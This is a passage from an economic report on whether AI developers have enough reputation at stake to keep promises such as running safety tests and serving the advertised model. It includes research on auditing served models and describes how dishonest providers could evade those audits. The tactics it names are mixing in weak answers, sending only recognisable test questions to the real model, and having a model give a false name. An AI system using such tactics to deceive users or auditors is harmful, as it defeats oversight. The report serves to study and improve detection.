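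A developer's revenue growth can slow when its models become less capable relative to its rivals'. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 percent in the third quarter, after 145 percent in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to model quality, noting that users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions seasonal effects, as well as data retention problems, which are closer to a question of trust. This is one commentator's reading of a single quarter, but it suggests that revenue growth can slow sharply without any broken promise.

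Customers who find it hard to switch also bring in profit that doesn't depend on trust. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note from a firm that sells investment data, estimates that half of a developer's lead on capability tests disappears in six to twelve months, while switching costs, such as the work of integrating a model into a large company's systems, last. If that is right, part of the profit comes from customers who would be slow to leave even after a breach, and an assessor should exclude that part from R.

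Evidence on how readily customers switch is indirect. The Indian Express reports that by September 2026, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much with the company, including those who cut back or left. Their use of AI grew quickly, but many of them could have been spending more with competitors as well.

There are also signs of customers switching models. *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, a report on the filing in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, gives figures from Vercel, a platform for software developers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled more than half of the platform's text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April. Because total use was growing, this could reflect new work going to open models as well as old work moving to them. Either way, developers on the platform were quick to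 try an alternative.

When customers can switch developers easily, their threat to leave is more believable, but rivals can also compete away the profit that the threat would put at risk.

### The price gap with open-weight models

Open-weight models offer a way to estimate how much of a developer's price is premium. Many companies can run the same open-weight model and compete to sell access to it, so in *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) expect its price to stay close to the cost of the chips it uses. If a trusted developer charges more for a comparable model that costs as much to run, the difference is its premium.

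Yeni Şafak reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. If the two models were equally good and equally expensive to run, half the price of Opus 5.5 would be a premium for trust. They may be neither. The same article cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Some customers will pay a lot for that lead, and that part of the price gap reflects capability. The comparison also assumes that Moonshot's customers pay nothing for trust in Moonshot. If customers distrust Moonshot more than they would distrust Anthropic after a breach, the gap overstates what Anthropic could lose.

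The Vercel figures also point to a large gap. Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the platform's spending, while open models handled more than half of its traffic. If both shares refer to the same month, Anthropic's customers paid on average at least about twice as much per unit of text as customers of other models. They evidently thought the higher price was worth paying, but the figures don't show how much of it was for better answers and how much for greater trust.

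Comparing the prices that different sellers charge for the same model would remove differences in capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) describes a model that had three prices at once when it was released, including a launch discount from its developer and the prices of resellers. An assessor could compare what customers pay a well-known seller with what they pay an obscure one, after allowing for speed and reliability. This would measure trust in the seller but not in the developer that trained the model, so it suits the promise to serve the advertised model better than the promise to run safety tests.

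### Falling prices and the premium

If prices keep falling towards cost, developers may soon have little premium left to protect. How fast prices are falling depends on what is held constant. Zhu cites work by Cottier and colleagues, published by Epoch AI in 2025, which found that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running a whole test rather than the price per token, because newer models often write much more text before answering. They combined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on standard tests. Among the models offering the best value, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on science questions and about 12 a year on mathematics.

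Gundlach and colleagues also tried to estimate how much of the fall came from shrinking profit margins. Open-weight models should have little margin to lose, so their prices mostly track technical progress. On mathematics, the cost of a given score fell 11.7-fold a year for all models and 4.7-fold for open-weight models alone, a difference they attribute to competition. On science questions the figures were much closer, at 5.3-fold and 4.6-fold. The error ranges are wide and overlap in both cases, so this is only weak evidence that competition was reducing the premium.

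Zhu estimates a slower decline because Zhu's price index covers models of all qualities, while the studies above follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Using 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale built from test scores, Zhu found that the price per token for a given quality fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an uncertainty range of about 10 to 59 percent. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. The data do not establish any decline in the price of a completed task.

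Zhu's most useful finding for estimating R is that the average posted price rose by about 7 percent a year, so the decline came entirely from models getting better. Developers sold each new model at roughly the price of the one it replaced. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that the cost of running the best available model on a test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, mainly because the best models did more computing per question. A developer that stays at the frontier can therefore keep its prices up while last year's models become cheap.

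More recent price cuts look sharper. According to Yeni Şafak, OpenAI cut one of its prices fivefold in July 2026 and Anthropic cut Claude Opus prices by 20 percent in September. The article also cites Morningstar, an investment research firm, for a 97 percent fall in the price of processing text with AI since the end of 2024. Customers switching to weaker, cheaper models could explain part of that fall, since they pay less even when the price of a given quality stays the same.

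Lower prices need not mean lower margins either. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that its September price cuts came with greater efficiency, "while preserving our margins". Margins rose steeply while Zhu's index fell, so the evidence does not show that falling prices have already left developers nothing to protect. Quick imitation is a more serious threat to R because it limits how long a developer can charge extra for a given model. A developer that stops releasing better models could lose its premium within months.

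### Company valuation

A company's market value is investors' estimate of all its future profit, discounted to today. It corresponds to R/ρ for the entire business, so dividing it by a discount rate again would be a mistake. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares in November at a valuation of about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar claims.

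That is a very generous upper limit on what a breach could cost. At the invented example's discount rate of 1 percent a month, a constant profit would have to be $11 billion a month to be worth $1.1 trillion. Anthropic's revenue at the end of October was running at $81 billion a year, or $6.75 billion a month before costs. Investors were paying for growth, much of it from models that don't yet exist. The valuation also includes the company's cash, which a loss of trust would not remove.

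It also moves a great deal for other reasons. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that, in the weeks before the sale, prospective buyers estimated the company's value at up to $2 trillion in early October, $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. On the first day of trading, the value briefly passed $2 trillion again. The $10 billion reputation in the invented example is less than 1 percent of any of these figures, so Anthropic could lose a reputation worth that much without anyone being able to pick out the effect in its share price.

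### When the rent grows or shrinks

The no-breach condition assumes that R stays the same forever, but a growing firm has more to lose, as Klein and Leffler remark, and a shrinking one has less. To put numbers on this, suppose the rent changes by a fraction g every month, so that next month's rent is R × (1 + g). With no chance of the relationship ending for other reasons, all future rent is worth

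R × (1 + g) / (r − g)

today, provided g is smaller than the discount rate r. For a one-off breach in the starting example (R = $100 million, r = 1 percent, q = s = 1), three cases compare as follows.

| Invented example | Most the developer can lose | Skipping $300 million of tests pays if q × s is below |
|---|---|---|
| Rent shrinks 4% a month | $1.92 billion | 15.6% |
| Rent stays constant | $10 billion | 3% |
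| Rent grows 0.5% a month | $20.1 billion | 1.5% |

A fall of 4 percent a month is close to 40 percent a year, the rate at which Zhu's index fell. It represents a developer that sells the same quality of model year after year and does not make up for any of the price decline by selling more. As the rent shrinks, a promise worth keeping now may not be worth keeping later. If q × s is 50 percent and skipping the tests always gains $300 million, this developer keeps its promise at first and breaks it after about 29 months. The calculation covers only a one-off breach because, when the rent changes, the conditions under which a single breach and a continuing breach pay are no longer exactly the same.

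Frontier developers' sales have been growing much faster than 0.5 percent a month. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose about 14 percent in October 2026, from $71 billion to $81 billion. A constant-growth formula can't handle that rate, because growth faster than the discount rate makes the total infinite. An assessor has to guess when growth will slow, and the total will depend heavily on that guess. Revenue can also grow while the rent shrinks, if new customers care mostly about price. The later steps of the example return to a constant rent of $100 million a month, which gives a ceiling of $10 billion.

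## Choose the discount rate and planning horizon

The $10 billion ceiling in the invented example depends on a monthly discount rate of 1 percent and the assumption that only a breach can end the developer's relationship with its customers. Doubling the discount rate halves the ceiling, so a poor choice of rate can make the assessment wrong.

The effective discount rate ρ combines two separate reasons for caring less about next month's profit, r and h. The discount rate r measures how much a developer prefers money now to money later. A developer that is certain to receive $100 million next month would still rather have it today, because it could spend the money on chips or repay investors who expect a return. The term h is the chance of an ending such as bankruptcy. A developer that didn't mind waiting at all (r = 0) but had a 3 percent chance each month of going out of business would still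 discount next month's profit at about 3.1 percent.

### The price of waiting

Keeping a promise is a kind of investment, since the developer gives up G today for later profit. The textbook choice for r is therefore the company's cost of capital, the rate it uses to judge its other investments. This is the average return that its lenders and shareholders require, weighted by how much money each group has put in. A cost of capital of 10 percent a year is about 0.8 percent a month. But the average covers everything the company does, and profit that depends on trust may be riskier than the rest.

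A developer that must keep raising money may have to discount the future at its newest investors' rate instead. Venture investors ask for high returns because many of the companies they back fail. If, for illustration, they want 30 percent a year, r is 2.2 percent a month. But part of that 30 percent already compensates for the risk of failure, so an assessor who bases r on the full 30 percent and also includes bankruptcy in h counts that risk twice.

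Managers' own plans may matter more than either rate, since managers decide whether to skip a test. A manager who expects to leave in three years, and whose pay stops then, has no financial reason to protect profits after that date. At r = 1 percent a month, three years of a $100 million monthly rent are worth about $3 billion. Owning shares lengthens a manager's horizon only if the manager keeps them. The share price can't reflect a breach that nobody has discovered, so a manager who sells before it is discovered avoids the loss when the price falls.

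### What could end the relationship

A model's lead ends soon, but losing it usually doesn't end the developer's relationship with its customers. Customers who trust a developer may wait for its next model, and in the earlier invented table the reputation rent falls by half when the developer falls behind. If losing the lead did end the relationship, PitchBook's estimate that half of a lead disappears in six to twelve months would put h between about 6 and 11 percent a month. An assessor should normally count the loss in R, not h. The exception is a promise about one particular model, when customers' distrust would not carry over to the next.

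Owners still collect the value of the company's future rent if it is taken over, because the buyer pays for its reputation at the sale. But a likely takeover changes the payoff from a hidden breach. If the buyer doesn't find the breach, the owners get paid for trust they have already put at risk.

### Why firms short of cash cut quality

Economists who study product quality have looked at bankruptcy more closely than at any other ending. *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* (Maksimovic and Titman, 1991) showed in theory that debt can make a firm's promise of high quality less believable. A firm that lowers its quality saves money at once and can use it to pay lenders. Customers leave later, and if the firm has failed by then, much of the loss falls on the lenders. The owners therefore have a reason for reputation milking, which means quietly lowering quality while customers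 still trust the firm.

Maksimovic and Titman also found an exception for firms whose assets would sell for a high price in liquidation. The owners of such a firm could exploit its reputation for short-term profit, then close it and keep the proceeds. If the firm has borrowed heavily, its lenders are repaid first from those proceeds, which makes the plan less attractive to the owners. Debt can therefore make the firm's promise more believable.

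Matsa (2011), in *Running on Empty?*, looked for the effect in American supermarkets, where one measure of quality is whether goods are in stock. The detailed records behind the US consumer price index showed which items were missing. Shortages rose when a chain took on a lot of debt. After leveraged buyouts, in which a buyer pays largely with borrowed money, items were out of stock about 10 percent more often, so a shop that would have had 50 products missing would have about 55. Matsa attributes this to chains saving cash for their debt payments, even though empty shelves can reduce sales and customer loyalty.

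Airlines show a similar pattern. In *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, Phillips and Sertsios (2013) compared airlines' mishandled baggage, punctuality and fares with their finances, using methods meant to account for the possibility that bad service causes financial trouble. Quality fell when airlines were in financial distress. Bankruptcy had a different effect, so the finding applies only to distressed airlines that have not filed for bankruptcy.

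None of these studies concerns AI. The supermarkets and airlines cut quality that customers could see; for example, passengers know when a bag is missing. A developer that skipped a safety test would be less likely to be caught, which suggests the same pressure could have a larger effect. But AI developers have raised much of their money by selling shares, and shareholders can't push a company into bankruptcy over a missed payment.

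### How short of cash the developers are

OpenAI is under more financial pressure than Anthropic. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), a Brazilian report drawing on the Financial Times, says OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, compared with $567 million for Anthropic. In September, OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time, but had not closed the deal. It has moved its share offering from 2026 to the first half of 2027. It also plans to borrow, but has no rating from the main credit agencies, which could make the loans more expensive.

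Its sales have also stalled. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story, puts annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's internal outlook. The company has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, which would be nearly $190 billion a year if spread evenly over the four years to 2030. By comparison, Exame reports that OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027.

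OpenAI is still some way from financial distress. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of the third quarter, enough to cover more than two years of losses at the latest rate. The cash could last longer, because the losses include pay in shares, or run out sooner if computing bills rise as planned. The weaker fundraising terms are also hard to translate into a discount rate, because investors pay less for a company both when they demand a higher return and when they expect smaller profits.

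Anthropic has much more financial room. Mowshowitz calculates from its prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, with positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Its share sale then raised another $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025.

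The weak point is Anthropic's spending on computing. Estimates of what it has agreed to buy range from $475 billion over ten years (The New Republic, *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, 2026) to nearly $900 billion (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Even the lower figure far exceeds its cash. In the latest quarter, its computing bill grew by about 77 percent and its revenue by 47 percent, although revenue grew by more in dollars (Protos, *LIVE*, 2026).

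Commitments like these work much like debt, but they lack what makes debt helpful in Maksimovic and Titman's exception. When the supplier owns the chips, the developer's owners could not have sold them and kept the money, so the commitment removes no temptation. If investors stopped funding AI, a developer with large fixed bills and falling revenue would be in roughly the position of Matsa's supermarkets. In an invented example, a developer that put its chance of failing at 10 percent each month would have a ceiling of about $820 million at r = 1 percent.

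### When developers expect AI to transform their business

A developer might also expect the relationship to end because AI transforms the business. If AI systems could do AI research without people, this year's subscriptions and contracts might count for little. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic makes "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, the core of its business plan and claims that it will lose to its rivals without it.

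Dates for such events differ by decades. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 30 percent chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records. Both dates are conditional on general AI arriving before 2100. The institute uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a very good professional in nearly all non-physical occupations.

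To see how much this disagreement matters, suppose that the arrival of such a system ends the developer's reputation rent, and that the chance of arrival is the same each month until it happens. The table applies these assumptions to the invented rent of $100 million a month, with r at 1 percent.

| Forecast | Implied h per month | Most the developer can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Clark: 60% by the end of 2028 | 2.9% | $2.5 billion |
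| Metaculus: October 2032 | 0.9% | $5.2 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts: 2050 | 0.2% | $8.3 billion |

The three forecasts concern different events, and the arrival of more powerful AI need not end the rent, since customers may then want a trustworthy supplier even more. But the planning horizon depends on what the people running the company believe. If Anthropic's managers agree with Clark, their horizon is short even if the institute's experts turn out to be right. The same belief may also lead them to expect a prize for arriving first, which counts toward the gain from breach, not ρ.

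### Transformative AI and interest rates

Expecting AI to transform the economy should also push up r, according to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. Their argument starts from a standard equation:

real interest rate = impatience + σ × expected growth

σ measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow today, so interest rates have to rise until someone is willing to lend. With impatience at 1 percent a year, σ at 1 and growth at 2 percent, the interest rate is 3 percent. If AI raised expected growth to 30 percent, the rate would be 31 percent a year, or about 2.3 percent a month.

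The prospect of human extinction should also raise interest rates, because savings are worthless to people who don't expect to be alive to spend them. So rates should rise whether people expect AI to go very well or very badly. Using surveys of inflation expectations in many countries, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish find evidence that long-term real rates are higher where people expect faster growth. They propose using those rates to forecast when transformative AI will arrive.

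There are several objections to inferring expectations about AI from interest rates. Most savers may never have thought about transformative AI, and the few investors who expect it may not have enough money to move the market. Those investors could also be right about AI and still lose money betting on higher rates if others take years to agree. The growth might not reach everyone, and workers who expect AI to take their jobs could save more, which would push rates down. Rates also move for other reasons, such as government borrowing, so a rise is hard to attribute to AI.

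The more important complication for an assessor is that fast growth would raise the developer's profits too. If the rent grows, the ceiling depends on the gap between r and the rent's growth rate. If σ is 1 and the rent grows as fast as the economy, the two effects cancel and the ceiling barely moves. It falls when σ is greater than 1, or when the developer's rent grows more slowly than the economy. The risk of extinction has no such offset. So an assessor shouldn't raise r to reflect an AI boom while holding R constant, unless there is reason to think this developer would miss out on the boom.

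### The case for a long horizon

Founder control and ownership suggest that frontier developers are more patient than these figures imply. Founders who can't be voted out don't need to please shareholders every quarter. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters through a single special share. The Korea Times reports that they own about 10 percent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so they have a great deal to lose in the long run.

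The company's legal form suggests the same. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence in the company's systems and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

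Investors also appear patient. Exame puts Anthropic's value at the start of December at about $1.4 trillion, which is around 190 times its annual adjusted operating profit at the third-quarter rate Mowshowitz reports.

Voting control lets founders be patient, but it isn't evidence that they will be, because a founder who thinks the decisive years end in 2028 can use the same votes to hurry. The special share has no claim on profits, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the trust is a weaker check than it first appears. The high valuation is also ambiguous, because investors might be paying for decades of ordinary business or for a small chance of an enormous win. Amodei's promise is one of the promises under assessment, so it can't serve as evidence that the company keeps them.

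Control and a large cash reserve are still good reasons to assume a low chance of failure for Anthropic, but they count for less at a company that needs new money soon. A planned share sale gives such a company reason both to make its short-term figures look good and to avoid a scandal beforehand, so the sale's net effect on whether it keeps its promises is unclear.

### A less patient developer

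Suppose the developer in the invented example discounts at r = 2 percent a month, about 27 percent a year, and sees a chance of h = 3 percent a month that the relationship ends for some other reason. Then

ρ = (0.02 + 0.03) / (1 − 0.03) = 5.15 percent

and the most it can lose is $100 million divided by 0.0515, or $1.94 billion. The ceiling has fallen by about four-fifths even though customers trust the developer as much as before and its monthly rent is the same. The change in r alone would have left it at $5 billion.

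With this ceiling, skipping the $300 million tests is profitable if q × s is below about 15 percent, up from 3 percent in the starting example. Secretly serving a weaker model, which gains $50 million a month, is profitable if q × s is below about 2.6 percent, up from 0.5 percent.

A monthly h of 3 percent is a strong assumption. It means the relationship has an even chance of ending within 23 months, which is close to what Clark's forecast implies if automated research would end the business as it now exists. A cash-rich company whose founders expect slower change might use an r of 1 percent and an h of 0.5 percent. The ceiling would then be $6.6 billion, and skipping the tests would pay only if q × s were below about 4.5 percent.

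## Estimate the chance that a breach is discovered

All the ceilings so far assume that customers learn of every breach by the next month. If the chance of discovery, q, is lower, the developer's expected loss falls in proportion.

### Why late discovery rewards poor quality

Milking a reputation, by cutting quality while customers still trust the seller, is profitable because the savings arrive before the customers leave. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concluded that reputations work imperfectly because they reward high quality after a lag. A seller whose customers can't judge quality in advance chooses a lower quality than it would if they could, even when customers correctly predict that quality.

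Shapiro (1980), in the thesis *Consumer Information, Product Quality and Seller Reputation*, also proved that a seller chooses lower quality when customers take longer to discover it. As an invented example, suppose customers pay $10 a month for each point of quality they expect, and a service with n points costs the seller n²/2 dollars a month. If customers could see quality immediately, the seller would choose 10 points. If they take K months to find out, the seller pays for an extra point every month but earns the extra $10 a month only after the first K months. The best choice is then 10 × δᴷ points, where δ is the monthly discount factor. For the less patient developer of the previous step, whose δ is about 0.951, that means 9.5 points if customers need a month and 5.5 if they need a year. A seller that discounts at 1 percent a month would still provide 8.9 points if customers needed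 a year.

Customers may also misjudge what they have used. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that good firms still end up with more customers when this happens, because fewer leave dissatisfied and more arrive on recommendation. When customers tell others only whether they plan to stay, their decisions have side effects on other buyers, but these disappear if customers share their estimates of quality instead. A post saying "I'm cancelling" gives other users little to check, whereas results from the same test questions asked every month give them an estimate. Noisy signals can also erode a reputation over time, which matters when judging a developer's motives.

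Short memories also help a seller that milks its reputation. *Limited Records and Reputation*, by Liu and Skrzypacz, models buyers who see only what the seller did in the last few periods. A seller can exploit its customers, behave well until the lapse drops out of the record, and then exploit the trust it has regained. Buyers who can tell that the seller is an opportunist may still buy from it while trust is rising, because the loss will fall on later buyers.

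With the invented reputation rent of $100 million a month, a developer whose customers forget a breach after three months loses only three months' rent, which has a present value of $272 million, compared with $1.94 billion if they never return. If customers forget that quickly, skipping the $300 million tests would save money even if discovery were certain. Complaints about AI models stay online for years, but new customers may not look them up, and those who do may decide that complaints about a replaced model no longer matter.

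### What can change behind a model's name

A developer can alter the service in several ways while the name on the bill stays the same.

| Change | What it saves | Why customers may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| **Compression:** storing the model's numbers less precisely | Memory and computing on each answer | The model keeps most of its ability |
| **Shorter reasoning** before each answer | Computing and waiting time | Answers get only slightly worse, and arrive faster |
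| **Routing** some requests to a cheaper model | The difference in running cost on those requests | Most answers still come from the advertised model |
| **Changed instructions**, such as a limit on length | Text that the model would otherwise write | The underlying model is the same |

Developers can make any of these changes openly. For example, according to *Google má problém*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, Google states that its Gemini app may choose a model based on the difficulty of the request, and that paying users who reach certain limits can continue with the weaker Flash-Lite. This does not breach a promise not to switch models without notice.

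*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes ways a dishonest provider can hide the changes. It can mix a few weak answers in with many good ones, or recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. It can also withhold data that would help an auditor, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each token. In March 2025, OpenAI disclosed the probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens and Anthropic disclosed none, though providers have ordinary commercial reasons to keep them private.

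### Testing which model answers

An outsider who suspects a switch can compare the service with a known copy of the model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected answers from both and measured how much they differed. They used 25 prompts, each the start of a Wikipedia passage for the model to continue, and cut off the answers at 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a false alarm rate set at 5 percent, their test detected compression or watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) in a median of 77.4 percent of trials. It detected a switch to a different model every time, except between some members of Meta's Llama family, where the rate was about 75 percent.

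Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that claimed to run Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published version. If all 31 had run that version, a 5 percent false-alarm rate would have produced one or two alarms. Each audit cost less than $1. A difference doesn't prove cheating, since a provider may have set up the model incorrectly.

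Partial switching is harder to detect. The test measures the square of the average difference between the two sets of answers. If a provider sends a tenth of its requests to a weaker model, the average difference falls to a tenth and its square to a hundredth, while the provider still gets a tenth of the savings from switching completely. An auditor would need roughly a hundred times as many answers to be equally sure, which would still cost under $100 at the prices Gao and colleagues report.

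Cai and colleagues ran the same test on small models and got much weaker results. The test usually caught compression less than 20 percent of the time, even when the provider compressed the model for every request. The median in the earlier study also covered watermarking and harsher compression, which may explain part of the difference. Cai and colleagues also trained text classifiers to tell compressed models from the originals, but these did no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is also fails, because models rarely state their own size correctly and a provider can instruct a model to give a false name.

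Newer audits are meant to distinguish dishonest model switching from harmless differences in settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes one that uses 80 samples to estimate the share of requests answered by a different model.

| What the provider changed | Estimated share from another model | How often the audit raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Every request went to a different model | 53% | 78% |
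| Same model, slightly different randomness setting | 4% | 8% |
| Same model, reasoning effort moved between minimum and high | 14% | 61% |

The audit rarely mistakes a small change of settings for a new model. But it underestimates a complete switch by almost half, and it often raises an alarm over reasoning effort without showing that effort was the cause. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers choose many settings without documenting them, so an auditor who compares a service with one reference copy will mistake those choices for substitution.

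These methods work best on open-weight models, because an auditor can run a trusted copy. Outside auditors have no such copy of Claude or GPT-6 Astra. They could save answers from launch day and compare them with later ones, but this would detect only a change and would miss a developer that had served a weaker model from the start. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) says that outside auditors usually see a fixed interface and have no access to the company's logs. Its method looks for clues in the summaries that some services give of a model's reasoning.

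The clearest evidence of false model names concerns resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 17 unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often to people in countries where the developers don't sell. They tested 24 endpoints (access points) from three of the services, and 11 failed a check that compares answers with each model's known response patterns. On a set of medical questions, the official version of Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82 percent and the resold versions about 37 percent. Zhang and colleagues note that a mismatch doesn't establish what the operator intended.

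The operators of 15 of the 17 services did not clearly identify themselves, and four services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing. Sellers like these have little reputation to lose, so the result is weak evidence about a developer with billions at stake. The auditors could also compare the services with the developer's own, but an audit of the developer has no such standard.

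Cai and colleagues suggest running models inside secure chips that certify which software is running. This could help detect a breach, but developers would have to adopt the chips. Shapiro's thesis gives a reason to expect too few audits even where they are possible. Whoever pays for an audit can't stop the findings from spreading to people who didn't pay. Informed customers also protect uninformed ones by keeping the seller honest, but nobody pays auditors for that benefit.

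More audits raise q, but they also produce more false alarms. Suppose ten independent auditors each have a 20 percent chance of catching a partial switch and a 5 percent chance of accusing an honest developer. At least one raises an alarm 89 percent of the time if the developer cheats and 40 percent of the time if it doesn't. Customers who had seen many false alarms would be right to wait for stronger evidence, so q should be the chance that customers both hear of a breach and believe the report.

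### The quality disputes of 2025 and 2026

The two Claude episodes show how long discovery can take when the developer itself is looking. In 2025, the earliest of the three faults sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer documents. Anthropic later reported that about 30 percent of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, sometimes made it output the wrong next word.

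Anthropic's own tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the company's engineers could read. According to its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had identified the causes by 12 September. Customers learned them when the company published an explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

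The 2026 dispute lasted about as long. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) counts six weeks of complaints. Besides lowering the default reasoning effort, Anthropic tried to clear old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week because two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. The remaining change was an instruction that told Claude to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one measure, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

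None of these changes affected the API, which software developers use to reach the models directly. An auditor testing Claude through the API would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse answers, so the API and Claude Code need separate estimates of q.

Some customers did investigate for themselves. According to *Mystery solved* (2026), a reposted press article, Stella Laurenzo of AMD published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files early in April, before Anthropic gave its explanation. Large business customers can do this kind of monitoring more easily than individuals can. Anthropic also credited users who sent specific, reproducible examples. But in both years, customers learned the cause only when the company published it. A developer that had lowered quality on purpose would have no reason to publish the cause, so discovery could take longer than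 it did here. However, engineers would have to carry out the reduction, and any of them might report it.

Google faced complaints about Gemini in the autumn of 2026. In a poll by the technology magazine Android Authority, reported by Centrum.cz, more than 60 percent of some 1,200 voters said the assistant had got worse in recent months. The voters chose to take part, so they don't represent all users. One commenter suspected Google of giving each request less computing power, but offered no evidence.

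### Telling milking from its lookalikes

Complaints alone can't identify milking, because users' standards rise even when a model stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), the Chatbot Arena study mentioned earlier, found that the same voters became harsher over time and that newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than those who had arrived in 2023. But the stronger model in each unchanged pair won the same share of decisive votes throughout 2024, so voters' preferences between the models hadn't changed.

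An assessor can correct for rising standards by comparing votes across models. Voters became harsher towards nearly all unchanged models at once, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu could estimate the drift in standards for one model from votes on the others. This correction cut the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 percentage points to 0.19. If users judge one model more harshly while their verdicts on unchanged models hold steady, that model has probably changed.

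A model's behaviour can change without its abilities getting worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of the model behind ChatGPT and found that they behaved differently on several tasks. Critics replied that these differences did not prove a loss of ability. For example, if a new version adds an explanation around its code, the answer will fail a test that tries to run all of it, even though the code works as well as before.

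If the model did get worse, the next question is whether the change saved the developer anything. Stray Thai characters saved Anthropic nothing, and the bug that cleared old reasoning made its servers reprocess more text, so neither looks like milking its reputation. The lower reasoning effort is harder to classify. Anthropic's stated reasons were long delays and users running into their limits, but a subscriber who pays a flat fee also costs less to serve when the model thinks less. Anthropic did not hide the change, yet most users stayed on the lower setting even after further notices.

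Timing can also help distinguish a bug from milking. A bug usually starts with a software update, while milking should be most common when chips are scarce and on requests that look least like tests. A drop in quality at busy hours would fit milking, but it would also fit a company struggling to keep its service running. Cai and colleagues note that a provider may reroute requests to balance the load without meaning any harm. Determining why a company did so would require its internal messages and routing rules.

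These disputes produced no evidence that a frontier developer secretly lowered quality to save money. That is weaker reassurance than it seems, because the inside accounts come from the company under suspicion, and a developer that successfully milked its reputation would leave few traces. The strict version of the promise avoids part of this problem because it ignores the developer's reasons. It counts both the misrouting of 2025 and the secret length limit of 2026 as breaches, although there is no sign that Anthropic meant to cheat anyone.

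### Safety work that users cannot observe

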